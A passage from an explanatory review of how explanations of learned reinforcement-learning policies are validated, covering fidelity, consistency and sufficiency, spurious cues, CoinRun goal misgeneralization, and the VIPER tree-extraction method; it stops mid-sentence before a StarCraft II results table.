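# Judging whether explanations of a learned policy are faithful

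## What a faithful explanation of a policy is, and how explanations are usually validated

A learned policy is a trained system that picks an action in each situation, such as steering left or braking. Most such policies are neural networks, and people cannot read from the numbers inside a network why it picked one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 238 papers directly within the field. Producing an explanation has become fairly easy, but checking that it is true of the policy is much harder. Researchers have mostly done this by measuring the explanation's error on data not used to fit it and by looking at a few examples.

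### Policies and how they learn

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a car it might be a position and a speed, and for a video game it is often the last few frames of the screen. An action is something the agent, the system that acts, can do next. At each time step the agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state. The policy, written π, is the rule that determines the agent's action in each state. π(s) = a means that the agent takes action a in state s. Some policies give probabilities instead, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. If the agent can access only part of the state, that part is called its observation, and the policy uses observations instead of full states.

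In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, called the return. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a small standard example called Mountain Car, in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the action is how hard to accelerate left or right. The policy learns by trial and error to build up enough energy to climb the hill, without anyone programming that strategy.

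Imitation learning trains a policy without using a reward. Researchers record the action that a demonstrator, either a person or another policy, takes in each of many states, then train a new policy to predict the action from the state. The simplest version of imitation learning is called behavioural cloning.

Neither kind of training determines why a policy acts as it does. Suppose that in every training drive, the car ahead brakes whenever the traffic light turns red. A policy that responds to the light and one that responds to the car ahead would take the same actions and earn the same reward, so training would not favor either. A passenger who feels the car stop could not tell which policy is driving.

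### Three forms of explanation

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes a small grid world that serves as an example here. Villagers farm, skeletons try to kill them, and a trained policy controls a soldier who can step in four directions or attack. In one scene a skeleton threatens a villager in the north-east of the map, and the soldier steps north. The three explanations of that step below illustrate the form explanations can take and are not results from the paper.

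A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers fit to copy the policy and then read in the policy's place. They run the policy, record which action it takes in which state, and train the simple model on those pairs, much as in imitation learning. Decision trees are the usual choice: they make up 17 of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières lists. A tree for the soldier might look like this:

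```
Is a skeleton next to the soldier?
  yes: attack
  no:  Is a skeleton within four tiles of the villager?
         yes: step towards the villager   (here, north)
         no:  step towards the bridge
```

A saliency map is a picture that marks how much each part of the input supposedly matters to the action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two main ways of making one. Perturbation methods alter a patch of the image and measure how much the policy's output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. The soldier's map would be a copy of the screen with bright patches over the villager and the threatening skeleton, and almost nothing over the trees and the water.

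A nearest-neighbour explanation justifies an action by showing the stored cases closest to the present state. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. "Closest" usually means closest in latent space, the space of the network's internal activations, not in raw pixels. For the soldier, the output might be five earlier frames in which a skeleton was close to a villager and the soldier stepped north.

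*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a surrogate that also explains actions by similar cases. It compares the present state with a small set of representative states, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities as evidence for each action. When Mario stands in front of a pipe, the prototypes that contribute evidence include another pipe, a hole in the ground and a brick worth hitting. The evidence for "right and jump" comes to 27.8, the highest of any action, so ProtoX predicts it.

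### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the policy's. If π̂ is the surrogate and D a set of test states, then for a policy with a short list of possible actions

fidelity on D = (number of states s in D where π̂(s) = π(s)) ÷ (number of states in D).

When actions are continuous, such as a degree of acceleration, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead use the average squared difference between the two actions. Under either measure, fidelity depends on D, so it changes with how often each kind of state occurs in the test set.

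An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produce the policy's actions. Its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished the two properties for language models and pointed out that an explanation can have either without the other. It warned of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

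In the grid world, an explanation can have high fidelity and be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the soldier's policy ignores skeletons unless they are right next to the soldier, and otherwise steps towards the villager whenever the villager is more than three tiles away. Skeletons get near the villager mostly when the soldier has wandered off, so in the recorded games "a skeleton is near the villager" and "the villager is far from the soldier" are true at almost the same moments. The tree above therefore has high fidelity, because it matches the policy nearly everywhere. It is also plausible, since a guard ought to respond to threats. But it is not faithful, because the soldier still steps north if we delete the distant skeleton from the scene. A rival tree that splits on the soldier's distance from the villager, but wrongly sets the threshold at five tiles, would use the right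 factor and could easily score lower on fidelity.

Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. Cheng and colleagues treat them as a single metric, which they measure by removing the features that an explanation marks as critical and checking how far the agent's performance falls. In *ReShap* (2026), which fits trees and linear models to game-playing policies, fidelity is agreement between actions. Saulières cites an overview of evaluation methods that defines fidelity as the match between an explainer's output and the model's decision-making process, which is what most others mean by faithfulness. A paper that reports "high fidelity" may therefore have measured any of these, and only its methods section shows which.

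### Settings, and the missing answer key

Every explanation method has its own settings, separate from the policy's. A tree needs a maximum depth, a minimum number of samples for a split, and often an error level at which splitting stops. The user must also choose which states the tree learns from. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that an agent visits some regions, such as the area around the starting point, far more often than others. They group the visited states into clusters, draw cluster centres evenly, and add random noise to get new states on which to query the policy. The number of clusters and the amount of noise are two more settings.

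Perturbation-based saliency maps need a patch size or a blur width. Some gradient methods average over many noisy copies of the input, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists the number of copies and the spread of the noise as settings. Others measure importance relative to a reference image that stands for "nothing there". *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) shows that one such method's map changes as the reference goes from black through grey to white.

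Anyone building a nearest-neighbour display must choose how many neighbours to show, a distance measure, the network layer in which to measure distance, and which stored cases may appear. The display in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) pairs each query frame with its five nearest neighbours, by straight-line distance after standardization, and leaves out frames from the query's own episode. Without this exclusion, the nearest neighbour would often be the frame just before the query, which explains nothing.

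Researchers can choose settings for an ordinary predictive model by trying several and keeping the ones that do best on held-out data, where the right answers are recorded. They can't tune explanations of a policy this way, because the policy's recorded data contain states and actions but not the reasons for those actions. The reasons lie in the network's computation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Asking people to write down the correct explanation does not help much either, because they would write what they find sensible, and tuning against their answers would optimize plausibility rather than faithfulness. The exception is a policy in which researchers planted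 the reasons themselves and therefore know the correct explanation.

Held-out error is a partial check on surrogates, because a surrogate outputs an action that one can compare with the policy's. A saliency map outputs no action, and a set of neighbours gives one only if the neighbours vote. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) concludes that such heatmaps cannot be tuned automatically, because no single metric captures how good an explanation is. In practice people often tune by eye. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021), on a method that explains text classifiers, describes this unusually openly. For lack of ground truth, the researchers generated explanations for 50 random training examples, read them, and chose the settings from what they saw. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*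 (2021) likewise reports that a choice in its nearest-neighbour baseline was based on visual inspection of the images.

### The usual recipe

A typical paper in this field validates its explanations in roughly four steps, though few follow them to the letter:

1. Run the policy, record states and actions, and fit the explanation to most of the recording.
2. Try several settings and keep those with the lowest error on the rest.
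3. Show a few examples in which the explanation looks sensible.
4. Leave a study with users to later work.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) clearly illustrates the second step. To explain a neural network's output at one point, the researchers sampled 10,000 points around it, set 20% aside, and fitted trees of increasing depth, up to ten levels, until one agreed with the network on 90% of the points set aside. They also tested their models on people. The threshold sensibly guards against trees that copy the network badly, but it can't distinguish between two trees that both pass and give different reasons. Picking the tree with the lowest error has the further drawback that it tends to favor bigger trees. When Ragodos and colleagues fitted trees to two Atari games as a comparison, a depth of ten already produced thousands of nodes, and going deeper would have added many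 more while improving fidelity by less than 3%.

Their own method, ProtoX, follows most of the recipe. The researchers trained agents on Pong, Seaquest and two levels of Super Mario Bros., then trained ProtoX by behavioural cloning on 30,000 state-action pairs. The training objective adds four terms that shape the prototypes, with weights that the paper describes as "subject to tuning". On 10,000 test pairs per game, ProtoX chose the same action as the agent 93% to 96% of the time. The researchers also trained an ordinary image network, without prototypes, on the same pairs to measure how much the prototypes reduced fidelity. It agreed with the agent 95% to 99% of the time, so the reduction was small. But since a copy without prototypes agrees at least as well, high agreement is not evidence that the prototypes are the agent's reasons.

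The remaining evidence for ProtoX consists of examples. One concerns a deliberately bad Mario agent that never jumps and so dies at the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal moment to a prototype from the start of the level. The researchers then masked patches of that prototype, measured how the similarity score changed, and found that only the sky seemed to matter. They concluded that the agent "only looks at the blue sky". But they had masked an input to ProtoX and measured ProtoX's own score, without changing anything on the agent's screen. The agent might well run right whatever the screen shows, and the masking test could not rule this out. The paper reports no user study, and its checklist marks the questions on human subjects as not applicable.

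ProtoX is not unusual in this. Of the 238 papers Saulières reviewed, which run up to 2024, only 55 included a user study, and 55 compared their explanations with those of another method. Gyevnar and Towers see an "overwhelming preference" in the field for measuring fidelity and performance. In the wider explainability literature, a 2023 review found that one paper in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, according to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger foundations. Some recent work goes further. *ReShap* includes a human study in which participants answered four questions about a decision tree, and it also recorded their trust ratings and the time they took.

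An explanation can be judged on whether it copies the policy's behaviour, whether it gives the policy's reasons, and whether it helps anyone. Held-out error is evidence of the first, at least for states like those in the recording. A few good-looking examples mostly show that the explanation is plausible, which doesn't establish that it gives the policy's reasons. Even a user study can mislead about whether an explanation helps if participants are only asked whether they liked it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness, so almost any method would look good compared with no explanation.

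## Formal analysis: what agreement with a policy can prove

Fidelity cannot score an explanation that outputs no action. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures of agreement, consistency and sufficiency, that apply to many more kinds of explanation. The paper is about classifiers, which assign a label to each input. A policy with a short list of actions is also a classifier, with states as inputs and actions as labels.

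### Consistency and sufficiency

Let e(s) be the explanation that a method gives for the policy's action in state s, and let μ be the state distribution, that is, how often each state occurs. Then

consistency at s = Pr[π(s′) = π(s), given that e(s′) = e(s)],

where s′ is a random state from μ. In words: gather all the states that get the same explanation as s, draw one at random, and see how likely the policy is to take the same action there as in s. The average of this number over all states, weighted by μ, is the consistency of the method as a whole.

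Sufficiency also counts states that the explanation fits but that got a different explanation:

sufficiency at s = Pr[π(s′) = π(s), given that e(s) applies to s′].

Dasgupta and colleagues use the example of a classifier that names the landscape in a photograph. Suppose it labels one photo "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". A second photo shows a zebra beside a baobab, and its explanation is "contains a baobab tree". The second photo is left out when measuring the first explanation's consistency, because the explanations differ, but it counts toward sufficiency because it contains a zebra. The sufficiency score therefore drops if the classifier labels the second photo anything but "savannah".

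The paper calls both measures "faithfulness", but they are closer to fidelity because they are defined only in terms of explanations and actions, not what inside the policy produced those actions.

The two measures are equal for a decision tree because the explanation of an action, which is the list of conditions on the path to a leaf, applies to exactly the states that end up in that leaf. Suppose a leaf holds 100 equally common states, and the policy steps north in 90 and attacks in 10. The chance that a random state from the leaf has the same action is 0.9 for each of the 90 states and 0.1 for each of the 10. The leaf's consistency is the average over all 100 states, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

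The tree does better than this. It outputs the most common action in the leaf, north, and is right 90% of the time. Consistency is lower because it is the success rate of a guesser who sees only the explanation and guesses at random, saying "north" 90% of the time and "attack" 10% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues call this rule the Gibbs decoder. Their optimal decoder always guesses the most common action.

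Writing E_G for the Gibbs decoder's error and E_O for the optimal decoder's, they proved that

E_O ≤ E_G ≤ 2E_O.

To prove this, let p₁ be the share of the most common action among the states that share an explanation, and let p₂, p₃, … be the shares of the other actions. The Gibbs decoder is right with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which can't exceed p₁ × (p₁ + p₂ + …) = p₁, so it never beats the majority guess. Its error is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …. The first term is at most 1 − p₁, and the rest add up to at most p₂ + p₃ + …, which is also 1 − p₁. The error is therefore at most 2(1 − p₁), twice that of the majority guess. In the leaf, E_O is 0.10 and E_G is 0.18, just under the limit of 0.20. If we know only that consistency is 0.82, we can conclude that the best guess from the explanation alone is wrong between 9% and 18% of the time. For a tree, that best guess is the tree's own output,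 so consistency is essentially fidelity on a different scale.

A low score can expose a bad explanation. LIME explains a model's output for one input by fitting a simple linear model around that input. Dasgupta and colleagues tested it on a model that outputs 1 when its two input numbers have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The model outputs 1 at (2.5, 0.5) and 0 at (−2.5, 0.5), but LIME gave the same explanation for both, with an importance of 0.44 for the second number and none for the first. Only the first number differs between the two inputs, so the explanation leaves out the number that changed the output.

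### When a neighbour "applies"

For nearest-neighbour explanations, Dasgupta and colleagues consider a method that keeps a fixed set of prototypes and justifies each action by showing the closest one. Consistency then measures how often two states with the same closest prototype get the same action. Sufficiency needs a rule for when a prototype p applies to a state, and they offer two:

- p applies to s′ if no other prototype is closer to s′.
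- p applies to s′ if the distance between them is below a threshold τ.

Under the closest-prototype rule, sufficiency equals consistency, because p applies to exactly the states that get p as their explanation. But a person looking at p and s′ can't check whether p applies to s′ without seeing all the other prototypes. The threshold rule needs only the distance between p and s′, but it can give a quite different score.

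Suppose a prototype shows a skeleton close to a villager, and the soldier steps north. It is the closest prototype for 40 recorded states. The soldier steps north in 38 of these and attacks in 2. Another 20 states would not necessarily be added by a threshold rule, since the two sets can differ, but suppose 60 states lie within distance τ of the prototype, including some that are closer to other prototypes. The soldier steps north in 42 of these and attacks in 18. For a state in which the soldier steps north, sufficiency is therefore 38/40 = 0.95 under the closest-prototype rule and 42/60 = 0.70 under the threshold rule. Shrinking τ would probably raise the 0.70, but the prototype would then apply to fewer states and explain less. Both rules also depend on a distance measure, and measuring distance in latent space has its own problems.

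### The score depends on the states

Like fidelity, both measures depend on how often each state occurs. If the 10 attack states in the leaf above become five times as common, perhaps because the game now has more skeletons, the leaf's consistency falls from 0.82 to (90/140)² + (50/140)² = 0.54.

Dasgupta and colleagues showed that the ranking of methods can also change with the population. They used Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and split the test records into two groups. Records with one label had a 75% chance of landing in the first group, and records with the other label had a 25% chance. They then compared the consistency of four explanation methods. Anchors, which explains an output by giving a range of feature values within which the output should mostly stay the same, was the most consistent in the first group, with a score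 of 0.934. SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input features, was the most consistent in the second, with 0.885. Which method is more faithful to this model therefore depends on the population. The researchers advise checking an explanation method on the population where people will use it before deploying it.

The choice of states can also change the reason an explanation gives. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on a toy dataset with two features, picked one point, and fitted linear surrogates to the network's outputs in circles of different sizes around it. The surrogate's coefficient for the first feature was positive in the widest circle but negative in smaller circles, so the feature appeared to raise or lower the output depending on the circle's size. The researchers recommend looking at a range of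 sizes rather than fixing one in advance.

### Explanations that nobody can check

To estimate consistency from a sample, one takes each state, finds the other sampled states with the same explanation, and counts how many have the same action. If no other sampled state has that explanation, there is nothing to compare, and Dasgupta and colleagues give the state a score of zero, so their estimate tends to be too low.

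In the worst case, it is provably impossible to estimate an explanation method's consistency from a finite random sample. Suppose a policy takes one action in half of an infinite set of states and another action in the other half. One explanation method gives every state a different explanation. Its consistency is 1 because no two states share an explanation. A second method pairs each state with one that has the opposite action and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. In any finite random sample, the chance of drawing both members of a pair is zero. With either method, an auditor would see explanations that never repeat and could not tell which method produced them.

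The difficulty already appears in ordinary experiments. When the "explanation" of a movie-review classifier highlighted every word in the review, its true consistency was 1, but the estimate was 0 because no two reviews were identical. A decision tree with 2,048 leaves also had a true consistency of 1 because it served as its own explanation, but the estimate needed 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9. Estimates for nearest neighbours needed more samples as the number of neighbours or stored cases grew. Consistency is hard to estimate for a display of five frames from a long recording, because two states share an explanation only if all five frames match.

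A partial remedy is to treat similar explanations as the same, for instance by rounding, but the score then depends heavily on the method used. On the Adult dataset, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02 with the raw numbers, 0.95 with one decimal place, and 0.15 with only the order of the features. On a chess dataset, keeping one decimal place left it at 0.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) extended the analysis to explanations that never repeat exactly but are meant to hold in a region around the input. To test such explanations, an auditor who sees only a random sample of inputs, outputs and explanations needs other sampled points inside each region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of the data, that takes roughly 1/λ samples. In an example with data on three nested spheres, they proved that a linear explanation of a point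 on the outer sphere either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of input features. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion, and a policy that plays a video game from the screen takes thousands of pixels as input.

This applies to outsiders, whereas researchers who have the policy can generate new states inside the region and run the policy on them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that such access may be the only solution. They also stress that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

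### Perfect consistency without the right reasons

SHAP has perfect consistency because its numbers for the input features always sum to the model's output minus a constant, the average output over some reference data. Suppose a policy chooses between stepping north and attacking, and its probability of stepping north is 0.30 on average and 0.85 in the present state. SHAP's numbers for this state then sum to 0.55. Adding 0.30 recovers the output, so two states with the same SHAP numbers must have the same output and therefore the same action.

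Any split of the 0.55 gives the same sum. A useless method that always assigned the whole amount to the top-left pixel would also have perfect consistency. SHAP's split isn't arbitrary like this, but the consistency score doesn't measure that.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as SHAP, whose feature scores sum to the output in this way and which treat features separately when the model does. They proved that, for classes of model as rich as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only these scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. A feature can have a score of zero even though small changes to it alter the output. This is a worst-case result and does not hold for simple classes such as linear models, but the researchers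 also found failures on eight standard datasets.

Plain gradients do not reveal the output, so they lack perfect consistency, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues found that gradients were often more reliable than SHAP for questions about small changes near the input. Ranking the two methods by consistency could therefore put the less informative one first.

An explanation can even encode the action. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) analyses methods that train one network to select a few input features and another to predict the label from those features alone. When the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under the training objective selects at most one feature, because the choice of feature is enough to signal the label. For the soldier, an explanation might highlight one corner pixel whenever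 the policy attacks and a different corner pixel whenever it steps north. One could then predict the action perfectly from the explanation, though neither pixel has anything to do with the action.

### Two cues that nearly always agree

Surrogates have a related problem that needs no code, only two features that go together, as with the soldier's two rival trees. The following example, an illustration and not an experiment, puts numbers on it. A policy has two actions and always follows cue A. Cue B agrees with A in 98% of states. We fit two surrogates. One follows B, which is easy to read off the state, so it is wrong only when the cues disagree. The other follows A, but A is harder to describe, and a tree small enough to read captures it only roughly. That surrogate is wrong in 3% of states, whether or not the cues agree. On 10,000 held-out states, the expected errors are:

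| | Cues agree (9,800 states) | Cues disagree (200 states) | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate on B | 0 | 200 | 200 (2%) |
| Surrogate on A | 294 | 6 | 300 (3%) |

If we choose by held-out error, we pick the surrogate on B, which gives the wrong reason. We also pick it if we choose by consistency, where it scores 0.96 against 0.94 if both actions are equally common. Testing on more states from the same distribution would only make us more certain of the wrong choice. With 1,000 states, the surrogate on B would have the lower error roughly nine times in ten, and with 10,000 it would practically always have the lower error.

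On states where the cues disagree, the surrogate on B is always wrong and the surrogate on A is wrong about 3% of the time. The ranking flips once the cues disagree on more than 3% of the test states. If they disagreed on half, B's surrogate would be wrong 50% of the time and A's still about 3%.

When the cues agree in 98% of states, the fault lies with the coarse tree, since a deeper tree on A might get below 2% error and win. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the trade-off: a surrogate has to be simple enough to read, but simplifying it reduces its fidelity. One could also compare the surrogates on just the 200 states where the cues disagree, but only if someone has already thought of both cues. If the cues agree in every state that ever occurs, neither remedy works. A perfect surrogate on A and a perfect surrogate on B then give the same output on every recorded state, and no amount of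 data from that distribution can separate them.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves in a simple case that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong input. The model checks whether one number is positive, and the explanation checks a different number that always equals it. Lakkaraju and Bastani also built a realistic version with records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their model was a readable set of rules that used race and gender, so they knew its reasons. They fitted three explanations, two of which could not mention race or gender, and all three matched the model on 97% to 99% of held-out cases. Other features in the records were correlated closely enough with race and gender to stand in for them.

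### CoinRun

The best-known case of this kind in reinforcement learning comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level, dodges obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. Since the coin is always at the far right, going to the coin and going right earn the same reward.

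Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

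If we fitted surrogates to such an agent using a recording of its training levels, one that heads for the coin and one that always heads to the right would match the agent equally well, because the recording contains no state in which the two goals call for different actions. The agent did respond more to one goal than the other, but finding out which required testing it on levels that were not in the recording.

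The agent's behavior in training fit both "heads right" and "heads for the wall", because the coin sat next to a wall. To tell these apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. The researchers also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Its estimates were highest at the wall and were not discernibly different whether or not a coin was visible. An explanation of the policy based on the critic would therefore have named the wall as the agent's goal, which is also wrong.

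In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. No one could have told from the training levels whether color or shape mattered, because the target was always a yellow line.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the original CoinRun result, and also that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found it wherever it was placed.

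Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the standard *CoinRun* agent depends on the coin. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that only moves right and sometimes jumps collected it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Their own method generated two candidate goals from unrewarded recordings of the new levels, and a person then chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm that generates the candidates is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it found them.

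## Held-out error: how well the explanation copies the policy

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate copies the policy's actions, but it cannot show that the surrogate chooses them on the same basis. A fidelity score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers computed it. Two teams can fit the same kind of tree to the same policy and report quite different fidelity because they tested on different states or counted errors differently.

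### Scores for discrete and continuous actions

For a policy with a short list of actions, fidelity is the share of test states in which the surrogate's action matches the policy's. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) draw the test states from runs of the policy and call the score "consistency". Dasgupta and colleagues use that term for an unrelated measure.

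An explanation can have high fidelity overall and still fail completely on a rare action. Suppose the soldier in the grid world attacks in 2% of states, and a tree matches the policy in every other state but never outputs "attack". Its fidelity is 98%, but it is wrong in every state where the policy attacks, and those may be the states people most want explained.

With continuous actions, the two outputs almost never match exactly, so researchers measure the distance between them. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares a robot policy's actions with a human demonstrator's by taking the absolute difference for each of the arm's six joints and averaging over joints, moments and the future steps that the policy plans in one go. The same formula can compare a surrogate's actions with the policy's. Errors grow with distance into the future, so a model scored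 over 100 planned steps will tend to look worse than one scored over 24.

An average difference also depends on the units. The usual way around this is

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and policy) ÷ (variance of the policy's output).

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that is no better than always outputting the policy's average action. Suppose a surrogate for the Mountain Car policy is typically off by 0.05 in its acceleration, so its average squared error is 0.0025. If the policy's accelerations have a variance of 0.25, R² is 0.99. If the policy accelerates gently and the variance is only 0.01, the same error gives an R² of 0.75.

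### Choosing the test states

Consecutive frames of a recording are nearly identical. If researchers shuffle all the frames and set a fifth aside, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training data, and a surrogate that has only memorized the recording will score well. Holding out whole episodes avoids this. Cowling set aside 25 of 225 demonstrations, drawn evenly from nine recording sessions, and wrote the scoring program so that it won't run if one of the 25 appears in a model's training data. The 25 demonstrations contain 13,372 frames but amount to far fewer independent tests, so Cowling calculates the uncertainty across episodes.

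Researchers must also decide who drives while they collect the test states. A recording of the policy contains only states that the policy reaches. A surrogate that acts on its own will sooner or later do something different and may end up in a state that the recording doesn't cover. If the surrogate disagrees with the policy on 2% of steps and the disagreements are independent, the chance of 100 steps in a row without one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance is very sensitive to the fidelity per step:

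| Fidelity per step | Chance of 100 steps with no disagreement |
|---|---|
| 93% | 0.07% |
| 96% | 1.7% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest agreement that ProtoX, the prototype-based surrogate, reached on its test games. So a copy that matches a game-playing agent on 93% to 96% of frames would rarely match it for many frames in a row.

Disagreements are seldom independent, though, so the true figure could be better or worse. They might all fall in one episode out of ten, with the surrogate wrong on 20% of the steps in those episodes. Fidelity is still 98%, but nine episodes in ten contain no disagreement. At the other extreme, a surrogate might never recover from its first mistake, because it ends up in states its training data didn't cover. If it disagrees with the policy at every step from then on, it will disagree on about 57 of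 100 steps on average instead of 2. Its fidelity is then about 43% on its own trajectories, compared with 98% on the policy's.

Which of these two numbers to use depends on what the surrogate is for. Fidelity on the policy's states is the right measure for explaining decisions the policy has already made. But it can be far too optimistic if the surrogate will act in the policy's place, or if people will use it to predict what the policy would do in a situation it normally avoids.

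### VIPER

The best-known method for making a tree that holds up on its own trajectories is VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It builds on an older imitation-learning method called DAgger and works as follows:

1. Run the original policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a decision tree to the recorded pairs.
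3. Let the tree act, and record the states that it reaches.
4. For each of these states, look up the action that the original policy would have taken, and add the pair to the data.
5. Draw a new training sample from all the data collected so far, picking costly states more often, and fit a new tree to it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

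Steps 3 and 4 come from DAgger. If an early tree drives the car into a ditch, the next tree trains on what the policy would do there. The first recording had no examples of this.

The weighting in step 5, which VIPER also applies to the first tree, is what Bastani and colleagues added. It uses the policy's Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the reward to expect if the policy picks the action in s too. The weight of a state is

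w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

which is the cost of taking the worst possible action there. Suppose a skeleton stands next to the soldier, and the expected reward is 10 if the soldier attacks and 1 if it takes the worst action. This state has a weight of 9. In an empty field, where the best and worst steps lead to 10 and 9.7, the weight is 0.3. VIPER would draw the first state 30 times as often as the second, so the tree spends its few splits on getting fights right.

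Bastani and colleagues show with a constructed example that unweighted agreement can prefer the wrong surrogate. An episode lasts T steps and the maximum reward is T. One surrogate always goes left, and the other always goes right. On its own trajectory, "always left" disagrees with the policy on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, yet it earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees on a share that doesn't shrink, but it earns nearly the full T. Counting disagreements therefore ranks "always left" first, but weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses reverses the ranking. They also prove that VIPER's parent algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than DAgger when some states are critical. If the surrogate is accurate in those states, the possible loss of reward grows in proportion to the length of the episode, whereas DAgger's guarantee allows a loss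 that grows with the square of the length.

"Always right" is clearly the better choice for replacing the policy, but "always left" is more informative about what the policy does at an ordinary step. Using the weights therefore assumes a particular purpose for the surrogate, and a tree produced by VIPER may describe the policy poorly wherever the choice of action makes little difference to the reward.

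VIPER's trees are about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes played perfectly on a version of Atari Pong in which the state is a list of positions and speeds. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents at once, describes VIPER as popular. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not give the best possible performance for their size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's tree will play badly if no tree can approximate the policy well.

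### Agreement and behaviour in distilled policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared these ways of collecting states on a large scale. They distilled neural-network policies that other people had trained, meaning that they fitted smaller models to copy them. This produced roughly 40,000 small policies: 35,000 for classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games in which the state lists the objects on the screen. Each small policy was a linear model, a decision tree, an oblique tree (whose splits combine several features), or a small neural network.

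Plain behavioural cloning on the policy's own states did worse than DAgger on the control tasks and the simulated robots. On Atari, the cost-weighted version of DAgger did best. The copies almost always matched the original policy's reward on the control tasks, but on the robots and the Atari games even the best method got less reward than the original on average. Among the classes of model, small neural networks tended to get the most reward on the control tasks, and trees tended to get the most on Atari.

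Kohler and colleagues scored the copies by reward, not by agreement with the original. They also measured simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a model's calculation by hand. To estimate it, they rewrote every model as plain step-by-step code and measured its running time and file size. They found that no model class had the best trade-off between reward and simulatability across tasks. The study is good evidence that a surrogate should train on states it visits itself, but it doesn't show whether the copies that earn the most reward also describe the original most accurately.

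Liu and colleagues measured both reward and agreement. They fitted surrogates to policies for StarCraft II, a strategy game, and compared DAgger and VIPER with their own method, FIPE, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the surrogate and the policy differ. In the hardest of their three scenarios the policy controls eight soldiers against eight. The results, averaged over ten training runs, were:

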